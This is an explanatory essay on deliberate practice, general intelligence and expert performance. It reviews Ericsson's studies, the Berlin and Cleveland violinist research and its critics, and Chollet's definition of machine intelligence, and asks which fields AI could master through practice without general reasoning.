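# General Intelligence, Deliberate Practice and What AI Can Master Without General Reasoning

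## The dispute and the terms it uses

Researchers who study expertise ask how some people come to perform far better than others at chess, music, sport, medicine and similar pursuits, and how much of the difference comes from training. Serious chess students, for example, work through the games of grandmasters, guess each next move, compare their guess with the grandmaster's move and look for what they missed. If several thousand hours of such training can make a chess master, does it matter how intelligent the learner was at the start? And would the answer be the same for someone who runs a company, or for a scientist deciding which problem to spend the next five years on?

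Francis Galton, the Victorian scientist who first studied eminence statistically, wrote in 1869 that eminence required inherited ability, eagerness and a capacity for very laborious work, and that heredity limited what training could achieve. The modern dispute began when Ericsson, Krampe and Tesch-Romer (1993) argued in *The Role of Deliberate Practice in the Acquisition of Expert Performance* that much of what people take for innate talent results from at least ten years of intense practice. Malcolm Gladwell's bestseller *Outliers* later popularized a simplified version of this claim as the "10,000-hour rule". K. Anders Ericsson, the psychologist who led the 1993 work, disowned that version. Ericsson and Harwell (2019) point out in *Deliberate Practice and Proposed Limits on the Effects of Practice* that Gladwell wrote about practice in general and never used the term "deliberate practice".

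### General intelligence in people and in machines

"General intelligence" means different things in psychology and AI. In psychology it refers to the statistical tendency of people who do well on one kind of mental test, such as vocabulary, to do well on others, such as arithmetic or puzzles about shapes. Psychologists summarise this tendency as a single factor, g, which describes differences between people. IQ tests estimate where a person stands on it. A pupil near the top of the class in French, English and mathematics probably has a high g.

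In AI, "general intelligence" means the ability to learn and solve many kinds of new problems. AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, lacked this ability. It could plan only in legal Go moves, and more Go training would not have taught it other tasks, such as booking a flight. A generally intelligent system could learn fields that its designers hadn't considered.

Confusing g with the broad human ability to learn leads to a bad inference. Everyone in a study of chess players, including the weakest player, has that ability. If a psychologist finds that g hardly separates strong players from weak ones, the finding leaves open whether something without the ability could play well. Programs have shown that it can in board games, which no comparison among human players could have shown.

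### What counts as deliberate practice

Ericsson and colleagues distinguish deliberate practice from work and play. Work covers paid services, public performances and competitions, where mistakes have serious consequences and people rely on methods they already trust. Play has no aim beyond enjoyment. Deliberate practice consists of activities "specially designed to improve the current level of performance", and it takes effort that people do not usually enjoy. In their example, a batter may face 5 to 15 pitches in a three-hour baseball game, and one or two of them might test a particular weakness. In three hours with a dedicated pitcher, the same batter gets several hundred chances to hit and can work on that weakness systematically.

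Ericsson's strict definition also requires a teacher. Ericsson and Harwell list four conditions, with the music student as the model case:

- A qualified teacher trains the student individually and picks out what the student can improve before the next lesson.
- The teacher conveys the goal well enough for the student to hold it in mind, for instance as the sound that a passage should have.
- The teacher prescribes an exercise that gives immediate feedback, so that the student can hear where the attempt falls short.
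- The student tries again, repeatedly, and closes the gap.

Most training falls short of this. *Beyond 10,000 Hours* (Harwell and Southwick, 2021), a defence of Ericsson's work by two of his collaborators, describes the weaker kinds of practice that he later named. Purposeful practice has the goals, concentration and feedback but no teacher. Naive practice is repeating an activity and hoping to get better, as in a weekly tennis game with friends.

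Researchers also dispute the definition of deliberate practice, because it determines which studies count as tests of Ericsson's view. Hambrick, Macnamara and Oswald (2020), in *Is the Deliberate Practice View Defensible?*, the most detailed critique, argue that he kept changing it. In some of his papers, deliberate practice requires a teacher, while in others performers can design their own training. He once cited research on Scrabble players as evidence about deliberate practice, and later wrote with colleagues that Scrabble players cannot do deliberate practice because the game has no professional coaches. Ericsson maintained that his criteria had stayed the same. In *Given that the detailed original criteria for deliberate practice have not changed*, a reply to an earlier version of the charge, he returned to the learning conditions in the 1993 article. The learner has a well-defined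 task with a clear goal, can perform it alone and repeat it, and gets immediate feedback that shows what to adjust. Ericsson's published work supports the critics on this point. Still, an inconsistent definition does not make the underlying idea wrong, and hardly anyone doubts that coached, focused training works better than repetition alone.

### Fields with a score and fields without one

Researchers who study experts first have to identify them. Objective performance criteria are agreed measures of who performs better, such as race times or chess ratings. A chess rating is based on results against other rated players. *Expert Performance* (Ericsson and Charness, 1994) describes a scale on which the average tournament player is rated 1600 and the title "expert" begins at 2000. Reputation is not an adequate substitute for such measures. Ericsson and Charness define expert performance as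 consistently superior performance on representative tasks that a researcher could give to anybody. The Dutch psychologist and chess master Adriaan de Groot had found such a task for chess decades earlier. He showed players an unfamiliar position from the middle of a game and asked for the best next move.

Ericsson and Charness acknowledge that this method leaves out major artistic and scientific innovations, because nobody can produce one on demand in a laboratory. Ericsson and the journalist Robert Pool set a similar limit in their book *Peak*, in a passage quoted in Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016). They list business managers, teachers, engineers and consultants among the people whose jobs lack objective criteria for superior performance, and they do not expect to find accumulated knowledge about deliberate practice in those fields.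 Ericsson therefore did not offer his theory as an account of how people become good at running companies.

An open-ended domain is a field whose problems vary and are not fully specified, so the performer must work out both what the problem is and how to solve it. Running a company is one example. A manager whose sales are falling may have a bad product, a bad price or a new competitor, and must find out which. The results of the manager's decision appear years later and are hard to separate from the effects of the economy, and the manager cannot go back and try the alternative.

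Some open-ended problems do have a score, though. A mathematician looking for a proof may have no idea which method will work, but a proof checker can easily and reliably confirm a finished formal proof. The mathematician's outcome is therefore checkable, unlike the manager's. This difference is important for machines because they can practise against a checker millions of times.

### Correlation and variance explained

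Most of the evidence about people consists of correlations. A correlation, written *r*, expresses how closely two measures are related across a group. It ranges from −1 to 1. At 1, a person's score on one measure exactly determines their score on the other. At 0, a straight-line rule can't use one score to help predict the other. A negative value means people who score high on one measure tend to score low on the other.

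Chess ratings give a way to see what a middling value amounts to. Ratings spread around the average of 1600 with a standard deviation, roughly the typical distance from the average, of 200 points. Someone who has to guess the rating of an unknown player does best to say 1600, and will typically miss by about 200. Now suppose that hours of practice correlate with rating at *r* = 0.5. Knowing the player's hours improves the guess, and the typical miss falls to about 173 points. Statisticians work with the square of these distances, the variance. The total is 200², or 40,000. The part left over after using the hours is 173², or about 30,000. Practice has removed a quarter of the variance, so it "explains" 25% of it, and 25% is just 0.5 squared:

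variance explained = *r*²

The share of variance a factor explains is the square of its correlation with the outcome, so even a fairly strong correlation can look small. A correlation of 0.7 explains 49% of the variance, and a factor needs an *r* above about 0.71 to explain more than half.

An explained share of 25% for practice means that differences in practice statistically account for a quarter of the variance in skill within a particular sample, not that a quarter of any one player's skill came from practice. It does not show that practice caused the differences, since children who do well early may practise more because they are doing well. The number also depends on who is in the sample. If a conservatory admits only excellent players, the differences among them are small, and a factor that mattered greatly for getting in may hardly correlate with skill among those admitted. This effect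 is called range restriction.

Measurement error also lowers the figure. People estimate their lifetime practice from memory, and do it badly. Researchers can correct for this by dividing the correlation by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities. Reliability is how consistent a measure's results are, with 1 as perfect. If *r* = 0.5 and both reliabilities are 0.8, the corrected correlation is 0.5 ÷ 0.8 = 0.625, and the variance explained rises from 25% to 39%. If both are 0.6, it rises to 69%. Nobody knows the true reliabilities, and Hambrick and colleagues show that the assumed values can determine whether practice appears to explain more or less than half the variance.

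### Three claims that people run together

"Practice is what matters" can mean at least three things. The necessity claim is that nobody reaches a high level without long training. The variance claim is that differences in practice explain most of the differences in performance between people. The irrelevance claim is that general intelligence (g) makes little difference once practice is taken into account.

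Hambrick and colleagues fully accept the necessity claim, that people have to acquire a field's knowledge and skill through some form of training. They disagree with the 1993 article's variance claim, that past and present practice could "largely" account for individual differences in final performance. The nearest statement to the irrelevance claim from Ericsson's side is in Ericsson and Charness, who wrote that IQ does not reliably separate the best adult performers in a field from less accomplished ones. This narrower claim still allows that intelligence may help beginners and affect who enters the field. The 1993 article also argued mainly against innate talent, which differs from IQ. Ericsson and colleagues noted that IQ reflects upbringing as well as genes, so a person could reject inborn talent and still think that intelligence matters.

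An example shows how the claims differ. Suppose four beginners take up chess, and Cleo and Dev learn twice as fast as Ada and Ben because they have a higher g.

| Learner | Points gained per 1,000 hours | Hours of practice | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 100 | 4,000 | 400 |
| Ben | 100 | 6,000 | 600 |
| Cleo | 200 | 4,000 | 800 |
| Dev | 200 | 6,000 | 1,200 |

Without practice none of them gains a point, so the necessity claim holds. But hours of practice explain only 26% of the variance in their gains. Speed of learning explains 71%, and the interaction between the two explains the remaining 3%. Cleo ends up well ahead of Ben despite practicing only two-thirds as many hours. In this group, the variance claim and the irrelevance claim are both false.

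Suppose only the hours change, so that Ada and Cleo practise for 1,000 hours and Ben and Dev for 10,000. Practice now explains 78% of the variance and speed of learning 13%. The variance claim has become true, even though the higher g still doubles how much a person learns per hour. A large share for practice therefore cannot show that intelligence is unimportant, because it may only reflect that some people in the sample practised far more than others.

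Hambrick and colleagues use a drawing of learning curves to show that every person's performance can rise with training while the correlation between training and performance across people is positive, zero or even negative. It would be negative if slow learners put in extra hours to keep up. Conversely, if practice leaves most of the variance unexplained, g does not necessarily explain the rest. Starting age, other abilities, luck and measurement error may also contribute.

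The two camps also disagree about how large a share would vindicate Ericsson. Hambrick and colleagues take "largely" to mean at least more than half. Harwell and Southwick call that bar unreasonable because the measures are noisy and luck affects success. They would rather compare practice with other known predictors, including intelligence. More than half seems a fair reading of the 1993 sentence, but the comparison is more useful for judging whether intelligence matters, if both predictors were measured in similar samples. Ada's group shows how much the shares can change when the samples differ.

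### Why AI forecasters care

Much of the training of AI systems looks like practice. A model attempts a task, gets a score, adjusts and tries again, far more often than any person could. If practice is enough to reach expert level and general ability adds little, developers could build suitable exercises for one field at a time and end up with expert systems across much of the economy without ever producing a machine that reasons generally. But practice may be enough only where someone can supply the exercises and the score. Other fields, perhaps including management and the choice of research problems, would then have to wait for general reasoning, after which machines could master them in quick succession. Studies of human experts help decide between these possibilities only to the extent that they cover fields beyond chess and music, and Sotala has argued that the evidence comes from just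 those fields that a machine could master without general intelligence.

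## Theories of when practice can replace general ability

Whether chess and music are special cases depends on why practice works in them. Harwell and Southwick complain that critics who correlate hours with results mostly leave out Ericsson's explanation, which is that hours matter only insofar as they build mental representations. A mental representation is any mental structure that corresponds to something a person is thinking about, such as the picture that comes to mind when someone mentions the Mona Lisa. One person sees her hairstyle and the landscape behind her, while another sees only a vague face. Ericsson thought experts differ from beginners in much the same way.

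### How practice builds expertise

A music student practising alone compares each attempt with the sound she has in mind and corrects the differences. As Ericsson and Harwell describe it, the weekly lesson adds a slower feedback loop, in which the teacher points out differences the student failed to hear. As she learns to hear them, she judges her playing better and can improve it by correcting errors she used to miss.

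A learner without that judgement gains little from repetition, because a wrong note is useful feedback only to someone who knows how the right one sounds. Ericsson and Harwell cite video recordings of children aged seven to nine who practised alone. Although the children could hear every note, they failed to recognise their mistakes and simply played the piece through a few times, with essentially no improvement.

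At the top level, the representation can become very detailed. The psychologist Roger Chaffin recorded the concert pianist Gabriella Imreh while she prepared a difficult concerto, and asked her to speak her thoughts aloud. According to Harwell and Southwick's account, Imreh sight-read the piece to get an idea of the whole, went through it bar by bar to settle fingering, timing and expression, and marked the score with changes she wanted to try. Once she could play the notes more or less automatically, she turned to finer matters. Her case illustrates what Ericsson thought practice produces, but a single case of a pianist who was already world-class cannot show that practice alone made her so.

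Everyday skills develop differently. A learner driver concentrates hard, makes fewer mistakes each week and after some months drives without thinking. Ericsson (2006) argued that people lose control over a skill once it becomes automatic. Ericsson and Pool's *Peak* goes further and claims that a doctor, teacher or driver with twenty years' experience is probably a little worse than one with five, according to a passage quoted in a musician's blog post, *Ericsson and Pool—Peak* (2024). The musician doubts that experience helps so little, and reports improving on the job along with a bandmate. They played the same simple music thousands of times and could hear each other's playing and their own faults every day. This anecdote is weak evidence, but it suggests that Ericsson separated work from practice too sharply, since the job itself provided repetition and feedback.

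### Getting round the limits of memory and speed

People can hold only a few things in working memory at once, and those who can hold more tend to score higher on intelligence tests. If playing chess well required holding a lot of information in working memory, general intelligence (g) would limit how good a player could become. Ericsson and Charness argued that training removes this limit, because performers acquire skills that "circumvent basic limits on working memory capacity and sequential processing".

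In their best-known demonstration, Ericsson and the psychologist William Chase had a college student, Steve Faloon, listen to lists of random digits and repeat them back. Hambrick and colleagues report that after more than 200 hours of training, he had gone from a typical 7 digits to 79. Faloon was a keen runner, and he turned groups of digits into running times. He might store 3492 as 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, a fast mile, and so remember one meaningful item instead of four separate digits.

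Grouping alone can't explain the result, because seven groups of four digits make only 28. Faloon must have stored most of the list in long-term memory, which has no such tight limit, and found a way to retrieve it in order. He did this by arranging the groups into larger groups with fixed positions, so that each position served as a cue for the digits he had put there. Ericsson and the psychologist Walter Kintsch named this arrangement "long-term working memory" in 1995. On their account, an expert stores new information in long-term memory as it arrives, using a structure learned in advance, and needs to keep only a few retrieval cues in mind. The same idea would explain why a chess master can remember an unfamiliar position after a glance, while a beginner sees some two dozen separate pieces.

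"Sequential processing" limits speed. Someone who found and pressed the key for one letter before looking at the next would type slowly, however quick their reactions were. Skilled typists read ahead and move their fingers towards later keys while still striking earlier ones. In the 1980s the psychologist Timothy Salthouse restricted how many characters typists could see in advance, and their speed fell sharply when they could see only a few.

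Researchers have drawn from these observations the circumvention-of-limits hypothesis, which holds that differences in general mental capacity matter less to performance as people acquire a field's specialised structures. Suppose two beginners differ by 10 points on a test of some skill because one has a larger working memory. After years of equal training, the gap might shrink to 2 points, stay at 10 or grow to 20. The hypothesis predicts that it shrinks. A steady gap would mean that capacity and knowledge contribute independently to performance, and a growing one would mean that abler learners gain more from each hour of training. Faloon's recall of 79 digits doesn't show which outcome is right, because nobody gave the same training to a student with an exceptional memory to see whether he would reach 79 sooner or go on to 150. Testing the hypothesis requires comparing people who differ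 in ability, as later researchers have done.

Representations built for one skill may not help with others, and building them may make a person worse at some. Faloon's training did not improve his memory for letters. Ericsson and Pool concluded that "there is no such thing as developing a general skill", and that a person trains to become a gymnast or a sprinter, never an athlete in general. They also cite a study of trainee London taxi drivers by the neuroscientist Eleanor Maguire, in which all the groups started with equal scores. After four years, the trainees who had qualified knew the city's landmarks far better than people with no training, but did much worse on a standard test of spatial memory. Those who had dropped out scored like the untrained group. The trainees were not randomly assigned to qualify or drop out, so other explanations remain possible, but the equal starting scores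 make it most likely that training worsened the qualified drivers' performance on the spatial memory test.

The claim that there are no general skills is too strong. Reading is a practised skill, and people use it in almost every field. *Ericsson and Pool—Peak*, written by a musician, makes a similar point about ear training, which is general within music but highly specialised in the wider world. Still, if Ericsson is even roughly right, a learner who relies on practice has to start again in most new fields, and can do so only where exercises already exist.

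### The limits Ericsson set

Harwell and Southwick cite page 98 of *Peak* to show that deliberate practice requires not only a teacher but also a field developed enough that its best performers clearly stand apart from newcomers. The same page rules out the managers, teachers, engineers and consultants mentioned earlier. Andy Matuschak's *Knowledge work rarely involves deliberate practice* gives three reasons for the exclusion: such work has no objective criteria and so gives poor feedback, its component skills are not clearly defined, and nobody knows techniques for improving them one by one.

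A field can have an objective measure of performance without having standard training methods. Commoncog's *The Problems with Deliberate Practice*, an essay on a blog about business expertise, quotes a passage in which Ericsson and Pool say that pop groups, crosswords and folk dancing have no standard training methods, while classical music, mathematics and ballet do. Ericsson adds, "I've spent my career studying this second sort of field." Yet performance on a crossword is objective, because the solver either fills in the grid correctly or doesn't. Max Deutsch, who sets himself learning challenges, later wrote a training programme for the *New York Times* crossword, and Commoncog reports that it seems to have worked. So if a field already has a good measure of performance, somebody may be able to invent the missing training.

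Deliberate practice is harder to apply in fields without an objective measure of performance. *Peak* advises readers in such fields to find the best performers, work out what makes them good and design training that teaches it. In notes on the book, also titled *Peak*, Matuschak points out that it is hard to know who the best performers are without an objective measure. Even where a measure exists, deliberate practice only covers skills that, in the book's words, "other people have already figured out how to do". It can bring a student up to the level of the best people in the field, but it doesn't show how to make a discovery that none of them has made.

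Ericsson was not always so careful. In a 2007 article for the *Harvard Business Review*, he and his co-authors recommended deliberate practice with a well-informed coach to readers who wanted "top performance as a manager and a leader". The introduction to *Peak* likewise offers the principles to "anyone who wants to improve at anything". Ericsson can therefore be quoted on either side about executives, but the narrower statement deserves more weight because his evidence came from fields that met his conditions.

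Matuschak doubts that the exclusion of knowledge work is permanent, and cites systems for taking notes and scheduling reviews as techniques that people can already practise. The Commoncog essay, written by a programmer, points out that one occupation can include some skills with established training and others without it. Programmers can train in software testing and database design using established methods, but no such methods exist for learning to work out how little of a client's request will deliver most of the value. Whether practice can replace general ability in engineering therefore has to be judged task by task, not for the occupation as a whole.

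### Why some fields teach better than others

The psychologist James Shanteau asked in 1992 why experienced people perform well in some occupations and badly in others. Sotala reproduces his list, in which the good performers include weather forecasters, livestock judges, test pilots, accountants and chess masters, and the bad performers include psychiatrists, court judges, parole officers, intelligence analysts and stockbrokers.

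Shanteau attributed the contrast to features of the tasks. A weather forecaster answers the same question every day using the same criteria. The next day's weather shows whether the forecast was right, and formal tools help explain errors. An intelligence analyst may get a different question each time, so lessons from one case are hard to apply to the next. Often nobody finds out whether the analysis was correct, and judgements about a foreign society are more subjective than measurements of air pressure. The list summarizes other people's research and can't show which of these differences causes the worse performance, because repetition, feedback and objective measurement tend to occur together.

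Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein tried to work out when expert intuition can be trusted. Kahneman had spent his career documenting errors of judgement, including those of experts, while Klein had studied firefighters and admired their intuition. In Klein's model, experts' decisions start with recognition. A fire commander sees a typical garage fire and knows at once which goals make sense, what to watch, what should happen next and what to do. The commander has to imagine how a plan would play out only when a situation looks unfamiliar, for instance whether a rescue harness fixed at a certain point would injure the person wearing it. Beginners have to reason through everything, often badly, because they don't know what is relevant.

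In 2009 the psychologists Kahneman and Klein agreed on when to trust this kind of intuition. By Sotala's account, they say validity is high when objectively identifiable signs reliably predict what happens next or what an action would lead to. They rated validity fairly high in medicine and firefighting, and practically zero for forecasts of long-term politics or individual share prices. To develop skill, people also need prolonged practice with fast, unambiguous feedback. Kahneman and Klein add that skill will then develop in "individuals of sufficient talent", so they don't claim that practice works equally well for everybody.

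Validity differs from certainty. Poker is their example of a game with a great deal of luck in which the best moves still reliably improve a player's chances. Luck does raise the amount of practice needed, and a small calculation shows by how much. Suppose that one way of playing a certain type of hand wins 55% of the time and another wins 45%. If a player tries each of them *n* times, chance alone will typically shift the observed difference by

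√[(0.55 × 0.45 + 0.45 × 0.55) ÷ *n*] = √(0.495 ÷ *n*)

For the true difference of 0.10 to be twice the standard error, *n* has to be about 200 for each approach, or 400 hands in all. A regular poker player can play that many. A chief executive who makes one large acquisition a year would need 400 years to compare two approaches in the same way. The cues may be equally valid in both cases, but only the poker player gets enough repetitions to learn them.

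More practice doesn't help where validity is close to zero. Kahneman and Klein discuss the psychologist Philip Tetlock's long study of political experts, whose long-range forecasts were no better than those of untrained newspaper readers. They blame the environment rather than the experts. If the three fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female, they argue, the twentieth century would have gone very differently, and no one could have predicted how. They conclude that "the task is simply impossible," but they are referring to long-range forecasts, and shorter-range ones may be different.

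In *Educating Intuition* (2001), the psychologist Robin Hogarth called a learning environment "kind" if its feedback is prompt and accurate, and "wicked" if its feedback is missing, late or wrong. He described a physician in an early twentieth-century hospital who was famous for spotting typhoid before clear symptoms appeared. The physician felt patients' tongues without washing his hands between examinations. Many of the patients he picked out did fall ill, because he had infected them. He came to trust a worthless method because the feedback, though plentiful, fast and clear, was misleading.

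Admissions officers face a less dramatic version of the same problem. They see how the students they accept turn out, but learn almost nothing about how the rejected ones would have done. An officer whose favourite criterion is useless can still see most of the admitted students succeed and conclude that it works. In later work with Tomás Lejarraga and Emre Soyer, Hogarth described the general problem as a mismatch between the setting in which a person learns and the setting in which they apply the lesson. This adds to Kahneman and Klein's conditions the point that more practice in a wicked environment may raise a person's confidence without improving their judgement.

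### Open-ended is not the same as hard to check

In the fields that these writers call difficult, the problems are usually new each time and the solutions are hard to judge. People who object that chess is unrepresentative tend to have both difficulties in mind, but a field can have either one without the other.

| | Result is easy to check | Result is hard to check |
|---|---|---|
| **Problem is fixed** | Chess | Routine lie-detector tests |
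| **Problem is open-ended** | Mathematical research that ends in a formal proof | Company strategy |

Lie-detector examiners, who are on Shanteau's list of poor performers, show how routine work can be hard to check. An examiner may use similar questions and read similar charts every week for twenty years without having to work out a new approach. But many suspects never confess and many cases are never clearly resolved, so the examiner rarely finds out who was lying. With so little feedback, even twenty years of repetition isn't useful practice.

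Mathematical research has the opposite profile, because a proof checker can determine whether even a wholly new idea works. Shanteau lists mathematicians among the good performers, and Ericsson puts mathematics among the fields with highly developed training. Both classifications fit the table better if checkability makes practice possible, and they fit badly with the view that practice works only on problems that stay the same. However, a proof checker can establish only that a theorem is true, not that it was worth proving, so a mathematician choosing a problem for the next five years is in much the same position as the head of a company.

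A field without reliable feedback can gain it if someone funds practice cases with known answers. Researchers can stage a mock theft and let lie-detection examiners practise on people whose guilt or innocence is certain. The examiners then get feedback they don't get on the job, but lying about a staged theft may feel different from lying about a real one, which would bring back Hogarth's mismatch between training and real cases. Business schools do something similar with case studies and simulated companies, but nobody can stage a realistic decade of competition in an industry, so company strategy is likely to stay hard to check for longer than lie detection.

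### Chollet's measure of machine intelligence

Sotala argues that current AI systems acquire something like an expert's mental representations. A deep-learning model, one built from many layers of simulated neurons, learns on its own which features of its data are useful. When such a model learns by trial and reward, it learns to estimate how promising each situation is, much as a diver learns how a good dive should feel. This comparison covers what the learner ends up with but not how much experience it needed to get there, which is the quantity François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, based his definition of intelligence on.

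In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) Chollet distinguished skill, which is how well a system performs a task, from intelligence, which is how efficiently it acquires new skills. A high skill is weak evidence of intelligence, he argued, because developers can buy it. They can write the knowledge into the program themselves or supply enormous amounts of training data. His measure therefore divides what a system achieves by what it was given. In simplified form:

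intelligence ≈ average over many tasks of (skill × novelty) ÷ (built-in knowledge + experience)

"Novelty" here means what Chollet calls generalisation difficulty, or how far the test situations go beyond what the system's training covered. A task counts for little if the training contained the answers. His full formula also weights tasks by their importance and defines the other quantities by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given result. No procedure can calculate these lengths exactly in every case, so the formula is more useful as a definition than as a calculation.

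Two systems might each start with 10 units of built-in knowledge and reach a skill of 0.9 on a task with a novelty of 1. The fast learner needs 10 units of experience, and the slow learner needs 1,000, or 100 times as much.

- Fast learner: 0.9 ÷ (10 + 10) = 0.045
- Slow learner: 0.9 ÷ (10 + 1,000) = 0.00089

A customer who only wanted the task done could not tell the two learners apart, yet the fast learner scores about 50 times higher. It would score 100 times higher if neither had any built-in knowledge. If its designers had given it 1,000 units of built-in knowledge, its score would be 0.9 ÷ 1,010, the same as the slow learner's. Learning a task with little training therefore doesn't prove intelligence if the designers built in the knowledge beforehand.

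Chollet built a set of puzzles, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), to test for this efficiency. Each puzzle gives a few pairs of coloured grids, usually three to five, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. *ARC-GEN* (Moffitt, 2025) describes one puzzle with three pink rectangles on a blue-green background, where the rule is to draw a green border around each rectangle and colour any holes yellow. Most people work out such rules quickly. Moffitt also wrote a program that can generate as many new examples as needed for each of 400 puzzles, and used it to make 100,000 examples for checking entries in a programming contest. Such a program makes it possible to practise a puzzle that was meant to test learning from a handful of examples. A system that succeeds after three examples gets the same mark as one that succeeds after 3,000,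 but only the first has shown much of what Chollet means by intelligence.

His distinction implies that a developer can substitute practice for intelligence in this sense when experience is easy to get and stays relevant long enough to make the training worthwhile. A chess program may need 100 times as many games as a person to learn, but it can easily play them against itself, so its inefficiency hardly matters. A system that learned company strategy by trial and error would need thousands of companies and several years of results from each, and the market would have changed before it finished.

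### Does general ability take over where practice fails?

If practice needs stable cues and good feedback, which open-ended fields often lack, it is reasonable to conclude that practice counts for less in those fields, except in work with checkable outcomes. It does not follow that general intelligence counts for more there, as many readers conclude, because the lack of stable cues and good feedback may defeat intelligent people too.

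In Shanteau's list, livestock judges perform better than psychiatrists and court judges, who have had a long and selective education and as a group almost certainly have a higher g. The comparison is loose, since the jobs differ in many ways and no one gave both groups the same task, but it does rule out the idea that intelligence automatically makes up for poor feedback. A higher IQ would not have kept Hogarth's physician from his mistake either, and might have led him to a more elaborate theory of what he was feeling on his patients' tongues.

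How intelligence could help depends on why practice fails. If nothing in the present predicts the outcome, as Kahneman and Klein believe of political events decades ahead, reasoning can't predict it either. If the cues are valid but cases are rare, an able person may have a real advantage. The executive with one acquisition a year can't wait for 400 results, but can study why earlier mergers failed and apply lessons from economics or from managing people. This is learning from fewer cases by using knowledge from elsewhere, which is close to Chollet's definition of intelligence. If the feedback is misleading, an able person may notice and find a way to get better feedback. The physician could have washed his hands before examining half of his patients and compared the two groups. General reasoning would then have made his environment kinder, and he could have learned from ordinary practice.

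The circumvention hypothesis offers a stronger argument for the importance of intelligence. It holds that g matters most to beginners and matters less as they build representations suited to their field. If so, g should continue to matter in a field where problems never repeat, because such representations can't fully form and everyone remains something of a beginner. The conclusion follows from the hypothesis, but Ericsson's critics dispute the hypothesis. Even if it is true, intelligence may not be enough to perform well in such a field. Klein found that beginners who reason carefully still do poorly because they lack knowledge, so an intelligent person who remains a beginner may only do less badly than the others.

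Ericsson's theory and the theories of domains allow for general ability to matter in open-ended work, but they don't show that it does. If intelligence compensates where practice fails, the correlation between g and performance should hold steady or rise as fields become less predictable, while the correlation between practice and performance falls. If poor feedback prevents anyone from becoming skilled, both correlations should fall. Sotala cites a meta-analysis by Macnamara, Hambrick and Oswald (2014) in which practice contributed more in more predictable activities, but both views predict that result. Measuring g in the same fields could distinguish the two views, provided that the researchers also had a trustworthy measure of performance. In fields where success is hard to judge, they often have only a supervisor's rating, and errors in the ratings would lower both correlations even if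 intelligence mattered a great deal.

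## Studies that count hours of practice

If practice works best where cues are stable and feedback is good, strong and weak performers in those fields should differ most clearly in how much they have practised. Most researchers testing this have measured practice in hours, a method that comes from a 1993 article by Ericsson, Krampe and Tesch-Römer. The best-known study in that article involved thirty violin students in West Berlin.

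### The Berlin violinists

The researchers asked professors at the Music Academy of West Berlin to name violin students who could become international soloists. The professors named fourteen, and the ten who agreed to take part became the "best" group. The researchers then chose ten "good" violinists from the same department and ten from the music education department, which had lower admission standards and mostly trained future teachers. They matched the groups by age and sex.

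Each student estimated how many hours a week they had practised alone in every year since taking up the violin. The researchers used these estimates to calculate each student's total hours up to age 18, so that the academy's routines would not affect the result. The best violinists had averaged 7,410 hours, the good ones 5,301 and the future teachers 3,420. By age 20 the best group's average had passed 10,000 hours, the figure Gladwell turned into a rule. Ericsson and colleagues reported a "complete correspondence" between the groups' skill and their accumulated practice. They also claimed that nobody who had fallen behind in practice could catch up with the best, provided the best kept practising as much as they could bear.

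The students also kept a diary for a week, so the researchers could check the students' estimates of their current practice. All three groups had overestimated by similar amounts, and Ericsson and Harwell report a correlation of 0.74 between estimates and diaries. The students therefore had a fair idea of how much they currently practised, but the researchers could not use the diaries to check whether a 23-year-old remembers how much she practised when she was nine.

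### The Cleveland replication

*The role of deliberate practice in expert performance* (Macnamara and Maitra, 2019) repeated the study with 13 violinists in each group. The best and good groups came from the Cleveland Institute of Music, and the less accomplished group came from the music department of the neighbouring Case Western Reserve University. Recruiting the 39 students took about four years.

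The new study was double-blind. The interviewers did not know which group a student belonged to, and the students did not know the study's purpose or that there were groups. In the Berlin study, the interviewers had explained the purpose to the students beforehand, and nothing indicates that the interviewers were unaware of each student's level. A student who believed that practice makes a great violinist, and knew her professors thought highly of her, might have remembered practicing more than she had.

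Ericsson's strict definition of deliberate practice requires a teacher, but the Berlin students had estimated only the hours they practiced alone. Macnamara and Maitra also asked the Cleveland students to estimate the hours they spent on activities that a teacher had designed for them.

| Average hours by age 18 | Berlin: practice alone | Cleveland: practice alone | Cleveland: teacher-designed |
|---|---|---|---|
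| Best | 7,410 | 8,224 | 6,251 |
| Good | 5,301 | 9,844 | 6,821 |
| Less accomplished | 3,420 | 4,558 | 2,799 |

In Cleveland the good violinists had practised more than the best ones, although the difference could easily be chance. Most of the best had practised less than the good group's average, and one of them had practised only 3,978 hours. Both groups had practised far more than the less accomplished students. Practice explained 26% of the variance in skill, compared with 48% in Berlin. The two percentages are not quite comparable, because the Berlin figure comes from combining the top two groups and comparing them with the future teachers.

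With 13 students in a group, the averages are uncertain. The published results are compatible with the best group having truly practised anywhere from about 5,200 fewer hours than the good group to about 2,000 more, and the Berlin gap of 2,109 hours is just outside that range. The Cleveland students may also have been more advanced, since the best of them had successfully entered 13 competitions on average, compared with about three in Berlin. The replication is therefore good evidence that skill does not correspond completely to practice, but only weak evidence that practice plays no part in the difference between future soloists and good violinists.

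Hours of teacher-designed practice explained 23% of the variance in skill and predicted it no better than hours spent practicing alone. The students also rated teacher-designed practice slightly less relevant to improvement, at 9.4 out of 10 compared with 9.9 for practicing alone. Macnamara and Maitra concluded that the definition of deliberate practice should not require a teacher.

Ericsson's 2020 reply to his critics, *Given that the detailed original criteria for deliberate practice have not changed*, addresses the definition, not the Cleveland data. He argued that a master teacher gives an advanced student a general goal, such as more emphasis or speed in a certain passage, and the student works out how to practise it. Because teacher and student design the practice together, the hours the student spends practising alone count as deliberate practice. This is plausible for a conservatory.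 It also means that the Cleveland study could not test the value of a teacher, because the students had had an average of five teachers each. Good teaching could make every student's hours more productive without making the number of hours a better predictor of who plays best.

However, Ericsson did not think a teacher was enough. He wrote that keen students who study tarot with an experienced reader are very unlikely to get better at predicting their clients' futures.

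### Combining the studies

Chance can strongly affect the results of a single study of a few dozen violinists, so researchers have combined many such studies in meta-analyses, which average the results and give more weight to the more precise ones. Hambrick, Oswald and colleagues (2014) reanalysed six studies of chess and eight of music. After correction for measurement error, practice explained 34% of the variance in chess performance and 30% in music performance.

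In one of the chess studies, Fernand Gobet and Guillermo Campitelli surveyed 90 members of a chess club in Buenos Aires. The hours that players had needed to reach master level ranged from 3,016 to 23,608. Ericsson and Harwell suspect that some of this spread comes from players who spent years playing socially without trying to improve. They may be right, but nobody recorded the players' aims each year, so it is unclear how much of the almost eightfold difference this explains.

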